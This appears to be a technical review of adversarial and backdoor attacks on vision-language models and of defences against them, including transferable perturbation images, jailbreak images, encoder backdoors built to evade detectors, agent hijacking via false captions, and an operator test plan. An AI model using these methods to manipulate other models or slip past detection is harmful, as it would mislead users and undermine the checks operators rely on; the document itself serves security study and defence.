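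One experiment used 16 vision-language models from the Prismatic suite, an open collection that pairs various vision encoders with various language models. A text suffix was computed on two of the models and tested on the other 14 without any image. Success ranged from 0% to 100%. It tended to be higher when the models shared a language model, while sharing a vision encoder made little or no difference.

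They then compared the visual tokens that these models produce for the same pictures, and no two models had similar tokens after the projector. When they computed harmful visual tokens directly, using only the language model's gradients, the tokens did work on other models. This is surprising because soft prompts, which are also vectors fed to a language model, did not. The result would make sense if the models in this test shared a language model or had closely related ones.

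### Translating a feature

The direction of the "bathroom" feature in CLIP can't be used to steer SigLIP until someone translates it. Often the vector is also the wrong length, since LLaVA-1.5's patch vectors have 1,024 numbers and those in Llama 3.2 Vision have 1,280. The feature's number in one SAE won't identify the same feature in another, because the numbering is arbitrary in each SAE.

The simplest solution is to find the feature again in the new model, as Li and colleagues did for SAUCE. Training an SAE on one H100 processor took them about 54 hours for LLaVA-1.5 and 72 hours for Llama 3.2 Vision. The same labelled pictures can then identify the features for a concept in both models. This is a modest amount of compute for a developer.

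A universal SAE is meant to translate many features at once. Each vision model has its own encoding and decoding matrices, but all the models share one list of activations. The SAE is trained so that the activations computed from one model's vectors can reconstruct every model's vectors for the same picture. Feature k then has a known direction in every model, so someone who has identified it in one can look up its direction in another. This solves the problem of the rotated network, but it doesn't guarantee that the second language model responds to the feature. A concept that only one encoder represents well may also be missing from the shared list.

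Another approach avoids translation by keeping the encoder and changing the language model. Developers can train a vision encoder with a small language model built from the early layers of a larger one, then attach the encoder to the larger model. The larger model can already use the encoder's output because the two language models share their early layers. A feature found with the small model keeps its direction, as in LLaVA-1.5-13B, but the larger model may describe it differently.

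### Altered images and unfamiliar encoders

An altered image can be given to another model unchanged, but it may fit the encoder it was made with too closely to work as well on others. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 1,000 images. Each image was altered to resemble a target picture in one encoder, then scored on how well it matched the target in another. Similarity scores for the same two pictures vary between encoders, so the scores are best compared within a column.

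| Encoder used to compute the image | Match in CLIP ViT-L/14 | Match in DINOv2-Large |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| DINOv2-Small | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| DINOv2-Base | 0.29 | 0.51 |

Images transfer better within a family of encoders than between families.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*, attribute poor transfer to the part of an attack that is specific to the encoder and has little to do with the picture. They computed pixel changes on real photographs, on random noise, and on the average of all the pictures in the dataset. The noise and the average show nothing recognizable, yet all the changes fooled the CLIP model they were computed on when added to real photographs. On models with a different design, the changes computed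 without a real photograph lost much more of their effect than those computed on photographs, but they held up better on another CLIP model. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) attributes poor transfer more narrowly to attacks that match only the encoder's final layer.

According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier attacks transferred poorly because they often changed background patches that the second model barely used. Their method finds the regions that best match a short description of the picture and concentrates the changes there. They computed each image using only CLIP ViT-L/14 and aimed only to make the caption wrong, as judged by a vision-language model. This worked for 55.4% of images on LLaVA, 39.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and 41.2% on InternVL3, compared with 46.0%, 31.4% and 31.6% for the best earlier method.

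LLaVA, whose encoder is the closest to the one used for the attack, was the easiest to mislead. The comparison with earlier methods is slightly uneven because the new method's budget of 8/255 is an average over the picture, so pixels in the chosen regions can change by more than that.

Zhang and colleagues also tested closed models, this time with images computed on three CLIP encoders and made robust to small transformations. GPT-4o captioned 80.0% of the images incorrectly, Gemini 2.0 Flash 66.8% and GPT-5.4 81.7%. These rates are higher than LLaVA's because the attack was stronger, so they don't show that GPT-5.4 is easier to fool than LLaVA.

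### Making closed models see a chosen picture

Until 2025, attacks that tried to make a closed model describe a chosen picture mostly failed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, examined the failures and found that about 20% of the answers were vague, such as calling the image blurry or abstract. In those cases, the changes to the image affected the answer but weren't clear enough for the model to identify. Their method, M-Attack, matches parts of the altered image to the target picture in several public CLIP encoders at once, which gives the changes more recognizable detail. When they matched whole pictures instead, the altered images came closer to the target in those encoders but had the lowest success rate on closed models.

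The model under attack described both the altered image and the target, and GPT-based scoring rated how similar the two descriptions were. An attack counted as successful if the score was above 0.3. With a budget of 16/255, M-Attack succeeded on 95% of 100 images against GPT-4.5, 94% against OpenAI's reasoning model o1 and 37% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

A score of 0.3 is a lenient threshold. As a second measure, people wrote a few keywords for each target, such as "kid", "eating" and "cake". GPT-4.5's description matched at least half of the keywords for 53% of the images and all of them for 15%. M-Attack could usually make the model mention something from the target but rarely describe the whole scene.

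Zhao and colleagues later improved the method and tested it on newer models, with the same threshold of 0.3 and GPT-6.1 Sol as the judge. The figures below are success rates in per cent for 100 images at 16/255, unless a column is labelled otherwise.

| Model | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | V2, all keywords matched | V2, 1,000 images | V2 at 8/255 | V2 at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40 | 60 | 20 | 53 | 44 | 13 |
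| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40 | 61 | 16 | 52 | 51 | 20 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24 | 76 | 18 | 61 | 49 | 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85 | 97 | 48 | – | – | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95 | 98 | 47 | 97 | 98 | 57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88 | 95 | 35 | 88 | 69 | 20 |

Adding two encoders from outside the CLIP family raised success to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol. A 2023 method that uses one encoder never exceeded 5% on any of these models, so chance matches can't explain much of the success.

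The figures for 1,000 images are more reliable. The usual set of 100 seems to be easier, since nearly every rate is lower on the larger set. Small differences between rates mean little, because the rates for GPT-6 Luna at 16/255 range from 58% to 76% across the paper's tables with the same or nearly the same settings.

Results for the original M-Attack allow a rough comparison over time. Its success rate on OpenAI's models fell from 95% on GPT-4.5 to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, while on Anthropic's it rose from 37% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. The cause is unknown. The judge also changed, but that is unlikely to explain such large changes in opposite directions.

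Reasoning about the image did little to protect OpenAI's o3 from the attack. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of images, even though o3 can zoom in on parts of a picture. In one case, o3 marked the altered area as uncertain and inspected it, but still gave an answer close to the attack's target.

People can sometimes see the changes at this budget. When Zhao and colleagues asked participants to look for altered images, the participants picked out 42% of those altered at 16/255 and 27% of those altered at 8/255. They wrongly flagged 2% and 7% of the unaltered images, respectively.

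In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) set a stricter rule, requiring the two descriptions to score at least 0.5 with GPT-4o as the judge. They tested five commercial models in August 2026, using 1,000 pairs of pictures and a budget of 16/255.

| Model | M-Attack-V2 | Jia and colleagues' method |
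|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5 | 55.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3 | 81.2 |

Their method matches groups of patches as well as whole pictures, and varies brightness and colour while computing the changes. In a test with 100 pairs, removing the patch matching lowered average success on six slightly older models from 85.5% to 69.2%.

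These attacks also work outside the programming interfaces that researchers normally use. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) gives examples in which the ordinary browser versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude all describe an altered image of a panda as a dog and an altered image of a pizza as elephants. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the attack works.

### Why images aimed at safety training failed to transfer

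These results seem to contradict an earlier finding. In 2024, Schaeffer et al. and Rando et al. separately computed images that made an open vision-language model comply with harmful requests. Gupta and colleagues write that these images had little or no effect on other models, even when computed on eight models at once. They explain this by treating an image as a change to internal vectors, which differ from one projector to the next.

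Taken literally, that explanation implies that M-Attack should fail too, because its images reach the language model in the same way. A better explanation is that the two attacks have different targets, and M-Attack's is another picture. Every vision-language model has learned to describe pictures of elephants correctly through its own encoder and projector. If the altered image looks enough like elephants to a second model's encoder, the rest of that model will produce the right words.

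An image meant to override safety training has no ordinary picture to imitate, so it relies on visual tokens that push one particular language model into complying. Other models have not been trained to treat those tokens the same way. This is consistent with the proof, which guarantees transfer only where two networks agree. Training makes models agree about ordinary pictures, and an image that imitates one stays closer to the inputs on which they agree.

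No experiment has isolated this difference. The studies used different models, and reaching a similarity score above 0.3 is much easier than getting a harmful answer. A proper test would compute both kinds of image on the same open models and try them on the same closed ones.

Some images computed through a whole model do transfer to another model. For example, Han and colleagues' images transferred between two closely related versions of Phi. The images in *VISOR++* that steer two models are weaker evidence of transfer, because *VISOR++* used the gradients of both models to compute them.

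*Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) is harder to reconcile with the other results. It altered the figures in research papers so that an AI reviewer would give the papers higher scores. Figures altered using one 7-billion-parameter model also raised the scores from models not used to make them, with an average inflation of 9.8 to 12.5 for the stronger of two methods. A higher score reflects a change in the model's judgement rather than in its description of the picture, so at least some changes in judgement can transfer. Perhaps the models associate similar visual features with good figures, and the altered images imitate those features.

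## Defending a system that depends on a shared encoder

Someone who runs LLaVA can replace its CLIP encoder with one that resists altered images and leave the projector and language model as they are. An attacker can also publish a copy of CLIP with a hidden flaw, and any model a developer builds on that copy will have the flaw too, whichever language model it uses. In both cases, the new encoder only has to produce nearly the same vectors as the original CLIP for ordinary pictures.

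### One encoder in many models

Training an encoder is expensive, so developers often take a public one and keep it frozen. LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, an open model based on DeepMind's Flamingo, both use CLIP ViT-L/14. MiniGPT-4, another open model from 2023, uses EVA ViT-G/14. A company can also use one encoder across a whole model family, as in Gemma 3.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured how well attacks transfer between two models that share the CLIP encoder. They changed each pixel value in photographs by at most 4/255 to spoil OpenFlamingo's captions, then gave the same pictures to LLaVA, and did the same in the other direction. On CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100, LLaVA's score fell from 115.5 to 25.5 on pictures made for OpenFlamingo, and OpenFlamingo's fell from 79.7 to 8.3 on pictures made for LLaVA.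 The two models use different language models and connect them to CLIP in different ways, so the shared encoder is the most likely reason that the attacks transferred.

### What a tampered encoder does

An encoder with a backdoor behaves normally until a picture contains a trigger, a pattern or object that the attacker chose in advance. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders*, measured how such a backdoor affects the text that a downstream language model writes. Their attack, BadVision, makes the encoder treat any picture with the trigger as one particular target picture, such as a cat lying on a carpet. The trigger is a faint pattern that is the same for every picture and changes no colour value by more than 8/255.

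After BadVision tampered with the vision encoders, LLaVA-1.5's captions mentioned the target image's main subject for 100% of pictures containing the trigger, across five image collections, and MiniGPT-4's did so for 98% to 99%. In one example, LLaVA described a bus at a stop as a painting of the Mona Lisa in a museum. Liu and Zhang also computed a single faint pattern to attack the original encoders. It worked on 10% to 53% of pictures with CLIP and on at most 3% with EVA, so most of BadVision's success comes from the tampering.

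The tampering barely affects normal use. With ordinary pictures, LLaVA's scores on eight benchmarks fell by an average of 1.4 points. With triggered pictures, they fell by an average of 77.6% of their normal value. LLaVA still scored nearly 35% on two question-answering benchmarks, but much of that was probably guessing. More than a third of the questions had only two possible answers, and LLaVA got 54% of those right, compared with 14.7% of the open-ended questions.

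The backdoor also worked in LLaVA-1.5-13B without further changes. The attacker doesn't need to know which models will use the encoder. The attacker chooses what the model reports seeing but has little control over the wording, as with altered images that imitate another picture.

### Detecting a backdoor

If an encoder is supposed to be an exact copy of a public one, a developer can detect tampering by comparing its file with the publisher's. Comparing the two encoders' vectors also works. On ordinary pictures, the tampered CLIP's vectors had an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 to the original's, while an exact copy would score 1. Neither check helps when the encoder is supposed to differ from the public one, because legitimate fine-tuning and training to resist attacks also change the vectors. A developer who downloads such an encoder from a stranger has no clean copy to compare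 it with.

DECREE, a detector for tampered encoders, searches for the smallest pattern that makes an encoder give similar vectors for different pictures. A tampered encoder often needs only a small pattern, so DECREE flags an encoder if the pattern is less than a tenth of the largest possible size. It caught an older attack, BadEncoder, in both CLIP and EVA. Liu and Zhang designed BadVision to evade this kind of search, and the patterns DECREE found for it were 0.220 of the largest possible size in CLIP and 0.498 in EVA, close to the values for clean encoders. Passing DECREE is therefore weak evidence that an encoder is safe.

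A system can also check each picture as it arrives. *BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a picture into 256 squares, covers them one at a time in random order, and passes each version through the encoder. With an ordinary picture, the encoder's output vectors change gradually. With a triggered picture, they hardly change at first, because the trigger determines almost everything about them. Once enough of the trigger is covered, the encoder starts responding to the rest of the picture and the vectors change sharply.

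To detect the jump, the method calculates the average cosine distance between the first five vectors and multiplies it by 50 to get a radius. It then groups vectors that lie within this radius of each other. If the average distance for a triggered picture is 0.0002, the radius is 0.01. A later jump of 0.3 would then split the vectors into two groups, and the method would flag the picture. An ordinary picture might start with an average distance of 0.004, giving a radius of 0.2, which is large enough to keep all its vectors in one group. The method uses only the first three-quarters of the sequence because even ordinary pictures change abruptly when little of them is left.

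Huang and colleagues tested this and two earlier detectors on BadVision in LLaVA-1.5.

| Detector | Triggered pictures flagged | Ordinary pictures flagged | Seconds per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchProcessing | 41% | 27.5% | 15.1 |
| DeDe | 7% | 29.7% | 1.0 |
| BackdoorIDS | 97% | 23.8% | 3.2 |

BackdoorIDS is much better at catching triggered pictures, but its false alarms would be a serious problem in use. In the test, 5% of pictures had the trigger. At that rate, it would correctly flag about 48 of every 1,000 pictures and wrongly flag about 226, so fewer than one in five flagged pictures would have the trigger. If only one picture in 10,000 had the trigger, there would be more than 2,000 false alarms for each triggered picture caught.

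Rejecting every flagged picture lowered LLaVA's caption score from 85.3 to 68.7. An operator could instead send flagged pictures to a second model with an unrelated encoder, since a trigger made for one encoder is unlikely to work in another. Huang and colleagues also found that different settings reduce false alarms but somewhat weaken detection. Detection of another attack on CLIP failed completely when the pictures were heavily compressed.

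Other methods are meant to remove the trigger. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) presents CLIPGuard, which divides the image into a grid, covers each cell in turn, and measures how much CLIP's output changes. It then outlines the objects or patches in the most sensitive cells and repaints the suspicious ones to match their surroundings. CLIPGuard requires only the encoder's outputs, so it also works when the operator can't see the weights.

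In a test with small photographs in ten classes, CLIPGuard lowered the average success of four older backdoor attacks from 98.4% to 3.2%, but accuracy on ordinary pictures also fell, from 90.0% to 84.0%. On a second set of pictures, attack success fell from 98.1% to 4.2%, but accuracy was only 58.3% even without the defence. That is surprisingly low for ten classes chosen to be easy to tell apart, so the second result deserves less weight. These tests all measured CLIP's own classification, and none used BadVision's trigger, which covers the whole picture.

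*C² ATTACK* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) showed for image classification that a trigger can also be an ordinary part of the scene, such as water or trees. Repainting such a trigger removes real content from the image.

*HalluProbe* (2026) looks for a backdoor in the whole vision-language model without knowing the trigger. It assumes that poisoned training biases the language model toward the attacker's target, so the model tends to hallucinate one word more often than any other. This may not work against an attack like BadVision, which leaves the language model unchanged and so does not create this bias.

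### Training an encoder to resist altered images

A hardened encoder is one whose training included altered images. The method in *Robust CLIP*, called FARE, starts from the public CLIP. Let f₀ be the original encoder, f the new one, and x an ordinary picture. The training loss is

L(x) = max ‖f(z) − f₀(x)‖², over all z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The condition means that no colour value in z may differ from the corresponding value in x by more than ε. At each training step, an attack first searches for the altered picture z that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output for x. Training then adjusts the new encoder's weights to reduce that distance.

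Suppose the original encoder gives (3, 1) for a picture. The new encoder gives (2.8, 1.1) for the same picture and (1.5, 2) for the worst altered version. The loss is the squared distance between the original output and the new output for that worst version, which is 1.5² + 1² = 3.25. For the unaltered picture, the squared distance is 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.05. The unaltered picture also counts as one of the allowed versions, so the loss can never be smaller than the error on it. Reducing the loss therefore limits the error on both altered and unaltered pictures, which is why LLaVA can use the new encoder without retraining.

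The method needs no labels. Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two passes over ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. They made one encoder with ε = 2/255 and another with ε = 4/255, then put each into an otherwise unchanged LLaVA-1.5-7B. They computed the attacks below through the model with the hardened encoder in place, so the attacker had full access to the defended model. COCO results are CIDEr scores, and the others are percentages. TextVQA consists of questions about words in photographs.

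| Encoder | COCO, unaltered | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, unaltered | VQAv2, 4/255 | TextVQA, unaltered | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 31.9 | 9.1 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 27.6 | 10.9 |

The hardened model still loses more than half of its score under attack. It also loses accuracy when there is no attack, by an amount that depends on the task. With the stronger version, accuracy falls by 8% of its original value on general questions and by 26% on questions about text, so an operator who processes scanned forms would lose far more accuracy than one who captions holiday photographs. The model's score on the POPE test, which measures how well it judges whether an object is in the picture, also falls from 84.5 to 76.3.

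Hardening works much better against an attacker who wants a chosen output. Schlarmann and colleagues tried to make LLaVA write six specific texts, including a command to send an email, using 25 pictures for each. All 150 attempts succeeded against the original CLIP even at 2/255, but none succeeded against the stronger hardened encoder at 2/255 or 4/255. Each attack ran for 10,000 steps. Attacks of 500 steps were much less effective, so a quick test would have made a model look safer than it was.

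This protection doesn't extend to larger changes. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, found that targeted attacks on the same kind of hardened encoder largely succeeded again at 8/255, and many of the attacks on closed models use 16/255. Hardening gave only partial protection against images meant to override safety training. At 64/255, LLaVA complied with 36 of 40 harmful requests using the original CLIP and 23 of 40 using FARE. Without an attack, it complied with 12 and 13, respectively.

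Hossain and Imteaj (2024), in *Securing Vision-Language Models with a Robust Encoder Against Jailbreak and Adversarial Attacks*, use cosine similarity instead of squared distance. Their method, Sim-CLIP+, trains the encoder so that its vector for an altered picture points in the same direction as its vector for the original. An encoder could satisfy this trivially by producing the same vector for every picture. To prevent that, the method holds one of the two vectors fixed while it adjusts the other, then swaps their roles.

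Sim-CLIP+ uses cosine similarity, which ignores a vector's length, although length affects the output of LLaVA's projector. Unlike FARE's objective, the Sim-CLIP+ formula also compares the new encoder only with itself, not with the original CLIP's output, so it does less to keep the vectors compatible with the old projector. This may explain why Sim-CLIP, the earlier version of the method, does slightly worse than FARE in the comparison below.

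### Encoders hardened from the start

FARE starts with an ordinary encoder and must keep its outputs close to the original's. The following year, *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) put encoders hardened at a much larger scale into LLaVA. In its sample captions, the model still identifies a kitchen at several levels of image corruption, and only once calls it "a room with a window and a sink".

Malik and colleagues tested this approach under attack. The best encoder of the same size as LLaVA's CLIP was AdvXLCLIP-L, whose original training on a web-scale collection of captioned images included altered pictures. Its vectors don't match CLIP's, so the team had to retrain LLaVA's projector and language model. They also retrained FARE and Sim-CLIP for 336 × 336 pixel images, LLaVA's usual size.

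The table shows average scores on two captioning tests and four question-answering tests, with an attack budget of 8/255. The simple attack uses one correct answer per picture to compute the changes. The strong attack uses several, then tries again with more precise arithmetic on pictures where the first attempt failed.

| Encoder | Captions, unaltered | Simple attack | Strong attack | Questions, unaltered | Simple attack | Strong attack |
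|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 54.5 | 12.5 | 0.0 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 87.6 | 39.0 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 25.9 | 14.2 |
| Sim-CLIP, 4/255 | 85.6 | 30.3 | 11.2 | 46.4 | 21.8 | 13.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 64.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 32.5 | 25.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L, LLaVA trained on altered pictures | 92.1 | 65.3 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 34.0 | 30.2 |

FARE's caption score under attack falls from 39.0 to 13.0 when a stronger attack uses the same budget, so readers can't judge how hard a test was from its budget alone. AdvXLCLIP-L keeps about three times as much of its caption score as FARE under the strong attack, and it also loses less performance on unaltered pictures. On TextVQA without an attack, it scored 39.0%, compared with 42.9% for the original CLIP and 31.0% for FARE.

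The last row shows the effect of also training the projector and language model on altered pictures. This helps only if the encoder is already hardened. With the original CLIP, the same training lowered the caption score on unaltered pictures from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the strong attack was still zero. Updating the hardened encoder during this stage also lowered the caption score under the strong attack, from 43.5 to 35.1.

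Retraining LLaVA for every candidate encoder would take a lot of compute, so Malik and colleagues choose one using a test that takes less. They fit a single matrix that maps the candidate's vectors to CLIP's, then check how well altered pictures can be classified from the mapped vectors. Encoders hardened only on ImageNet did poorly on this test. One of them also did poorly in LLaVA, scoring just 54.3 on captions for unaltered pictures.

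An operator who can't retrain the model is limited to encoders like FARE, which work with the existing projector. A developer who is training a model anyway has a good reason to start with one like AdvXLCLIP-L. These results come from LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, so they don't show how much hardening would degrade a model such as Qwen3-VL, which trains its encoder further and uses features from several of its layers.

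### Cleaning the picture first

A run-time defence changes the picture before it reaches the encoder and leaves the model unchanged. The simplest version adds random noise, which disrupts an attacker's changes more than the visible scene because those changes depend on precise pixel values. In LLaVA with the original CLIP, adding noise raised the average similarity between the visual tokens of an altered picture and those of its unaltered version from 0.53 to 0.71.

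This defence raised scores from near zero to about the level of the hardened encoders, with little loss on unaltered pictures. It worked even when Malik and colleagues computed the attack over many noisy copies to counter it. But they caution that the benefit doesn't hold against an attacker who knows everything about the defence and adapts to it. Adding a warning to the prompt that the picture might be altered helped only slightly.

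Purification adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, but too much destroys real detail, which the diffusion model then replaces with invented detail. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffCAP, a method that sets the amount of noise separately for each picture.

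At time t, the noisy picture is

xₜ = √α(t) x + √(1 − α(t)) n

Here n is random noise and α(t) falls from 1 toward 0 as t increases. After each small step, DiffCAP passes the picture through a CLIP encoder and compares the embedding with the one from the previous step. When their cosine similarity reaches 0.96, DiffCAP stops adding noise and runs the diffusion model. The authors chose this threshold using 100 pairs of original and altered pictures, looking for the point at which both kinds respond to more noise in the same way.

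The table gives results for LLaVA-1.5-7B at 4/255. The attacks were computed on the model without purification. DiffPure is an earlier method that uses a fixed amount of noise.

| Defence | COCO, unaltered | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, unaltered | VQAv2, 4/255 | TextVQA, unaltered | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 37.1 | 0.0 |
| DiffPure | 106.5 | 105.0 | 67.3 | 66.0 | 20.9 | 22.2 |
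| DiffCAP | 120.4 | 116.9 | 70.3 | 68.5 | 28.3 | 28.9 |

Purification removes almost all of the effect of these attacks on captions. But it lowers LLaVA's score on questions about text by about a quarter, roughly as much as the stronger FARE encoder does. Noise easily obscures small letters, and the diffusion model may not restore them correctly. DiffCAP took about 1.1 seconds per picture, compared with 2.3 for DiffPure.

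A third method, CLIPure, shows why a defence designed for CLIP may fail in LLaVA. It corrects CLIP's whole-image vector, which LLaVA discards. With CLIPure, LLaVA's COCO score under attack was 3.4.

Comparing DiffCAP with FARE on these figures would be unfair, because the attacks on FARE had full access to the hardened encoder, while those on DiffCAP did not account for the purification. Fu and colleagues therefore ran a second test at 8/255 in which the attacker knew about the defence, approximated its gradients and averaged over its randomness. With the defence on, LLaVA still scored 114.9 on COCO under this attack, compared with 122.2 on unaltered pictures.

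That test was probably too easy. With no defence, the standard attack in this experiment left LLaVA with a COCO score of 11.3 at 8/255, while the attack in the main experiment left it with 3.1 at half that budget. VQAv2 accuracy was 23.4%, compared with 0% in the main experiment. A larger budget should do more damage, so this experiment seems to have used a weaker attack. Stronger attacks lowered FARE's scores considerably, and they may do the same here.

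Purification is also less effective against tampered encoders. Huang and colleagues found that one diffusion-based method, SampDetox, lowered BadVision's success rate from 99% to 44%, and another, ZIP, lowered it only to 82%. Training has made the encoder respond strongly to the trigger, so the trigger can still work when partly erased.

### Words written in the picture

An attacker can sometimes mislead an encoder without computing anything. CLIP learned from captioned pictures, many of which contain writing, and it may classify a photograph by a word written on it. For example, writing "tiger" across a picture of something else can make CLIP classify it as a tiger. A perturbation budget doesn't help here because the change is visible.

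One fix is to set CLIP's SAE features for written words to zero, as Joseph and colleagues did in the test described earlier. They compared it with Defense-Prefix, which adds a trained token to the class names that CLIP's text encoder processes. The figures show the percentage of pictures classified correctly in three sets of pictures with misleading words.

| Defence | RTA-100 | PAINT | Materzyńska et al. |
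|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66 | 63 | 54 |
| Defense-Prefix | 73 | 66 | 83 |
| Features set to zero | 72 | 67 | 79 |
| Both | 73 | 67 | 88 |

The two defences perform about equally well, but only the second could work in LLaVA, which has no CLIP text encoder. It would need adapting, because Joseph and colleagues edited the last layer of a smaller CLIP, while LLaVA uses the second-to-last layer of a larger one. Their method of finding the features should still work at that layer. They compared pictures with and without added words, then added any feature whose direction had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with one already on the list.

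Setting these features to zero barely reduced ImageNet accuracy, but ImageNet hardly tests reading. A model that has to read labels or invoices may need the same features, so removing them could reduce its accuracy much more. CLIPGuard, which repaints suspicious writing, has the same problem. It lowered the success rate of misleading words in CLIP classification from 95.3% to 5.0%, but it has no obvious way to distinguish a false label from a street sign.

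Models also differ in how they respond to writing. Wang, Wang and Cai (2025), in *Cure or Poison?*, put each question into the picture itself, in a white strip below the photograph. The questions came from POPE and asked whether an object was present. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Input | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question as text | 84.0 | 80.2 |
| Question as text, blank strip in picture | 84.0 | 80.5 |
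| Question as text and in picture | 64.0 | 83.0 |
| Question only in picture, with an instruction to answer it | 55.0 | 82.1 |
| Question only in picture, no instruction | – | 84.3 |

LLaVA lost 20 points when the question also appeared in the picture. When the question was only in the picture, LLaVA answered "yes" 99% of the time. Qwen improved slightly in every version. The blank strip made almost no difference, so the cause is the writing, not the change in layout.

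Wang and colleagues attribute LLaVA's failure to CLIP, whose last layer gives unusually high attention to the written area. This is plausible, but LLaVA doesn't use that layer's output, and LLaVA and Qwen also differ in their language models and training. The words in this test were also correct for the task, so Qwen's better results show that it can handle writing in a picture. A model that reads well might be more likely to be misled by a false label.

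### A test plan for an operator

The following order puts the cheapest check first and tests the complete system last.

1. Verify the encoder's origin. Compare its file with the original publisher's. If it has had further training, ask for a record of that training and run the same ordinary pictures through it and its public ancestor. A large difference needs an explanation, but a small one doesn't rule out a backdoor, as BadVision's similarity of 0.95 shows. For an encoder from an unknown source, add a detector that checks individual pictures, and measure its false alarms on the system's normal traffic.

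2. Attack the complete system, with every defence switched on. Use untargeted attacks to see how much accuracy remains and targeted ones to see whether an attacker can obtain a particular harmful output. Test at 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, and report the number of steps as well as the budget. The attacker in these tests should know about the defences, and the results should include unaltered pictures and random noise of the same size for comparison. Zero successes in 150 attempts are still compatible with a true success rate of about 2%. It takes about 600 attempts without a success to bring that limit down to 0.5%.

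3. Test images computed on the public version of the encoder. An outsider who can't obtain the deployed weights can still do this. LLaVA with the stronger FARE encoder scored 105.3 on pictures made for LLaVA with the original CLIP, slightly above its usual COCO score. That result offers little comfort if the replacement is itself a public download, because an attacker can then compute the images on the replacement. Include attacks that combine several public encoders, since these have worked on closed models.

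4. Measure accuracy on ordinary pictures after adding each defence, and again with all of them together. Use pictures from the actual task. An average over general benchmarks can hide a large loss in reading text, and hardening and purification each caused such a loss in LLaVA. Suppressing the features for written words might add to it. Record the delay as well, because a detector that takes three seconds and a purifier that takes one may be acceptable for reviewing documents but too slow for a program that clicks through web pages.

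5. List every action that the model's text can cause, and find out what happens if the text is wrong. This doesn't require an attack. The operator can replace the model's description of a picture with a false one and watch what the rest of the system does, counting completed actions such as payments or sent emails. If a false description leads to something irreversible, the system should ask a person or check a source that doesn't depend on the same encoder. A second component that reads the same false caption is no safeguard, and it made the web agents in Wu and colleagues' tests easier to hijack.
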